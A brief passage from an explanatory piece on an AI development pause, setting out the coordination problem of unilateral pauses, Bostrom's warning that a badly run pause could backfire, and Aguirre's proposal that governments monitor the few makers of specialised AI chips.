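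Waiting also helps only if nearly everyone waits, since a country that paused alone would give up benefits and still face most of the risk. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Aguirre answers that only a few companies make the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, so governments could check who is using them and for what.
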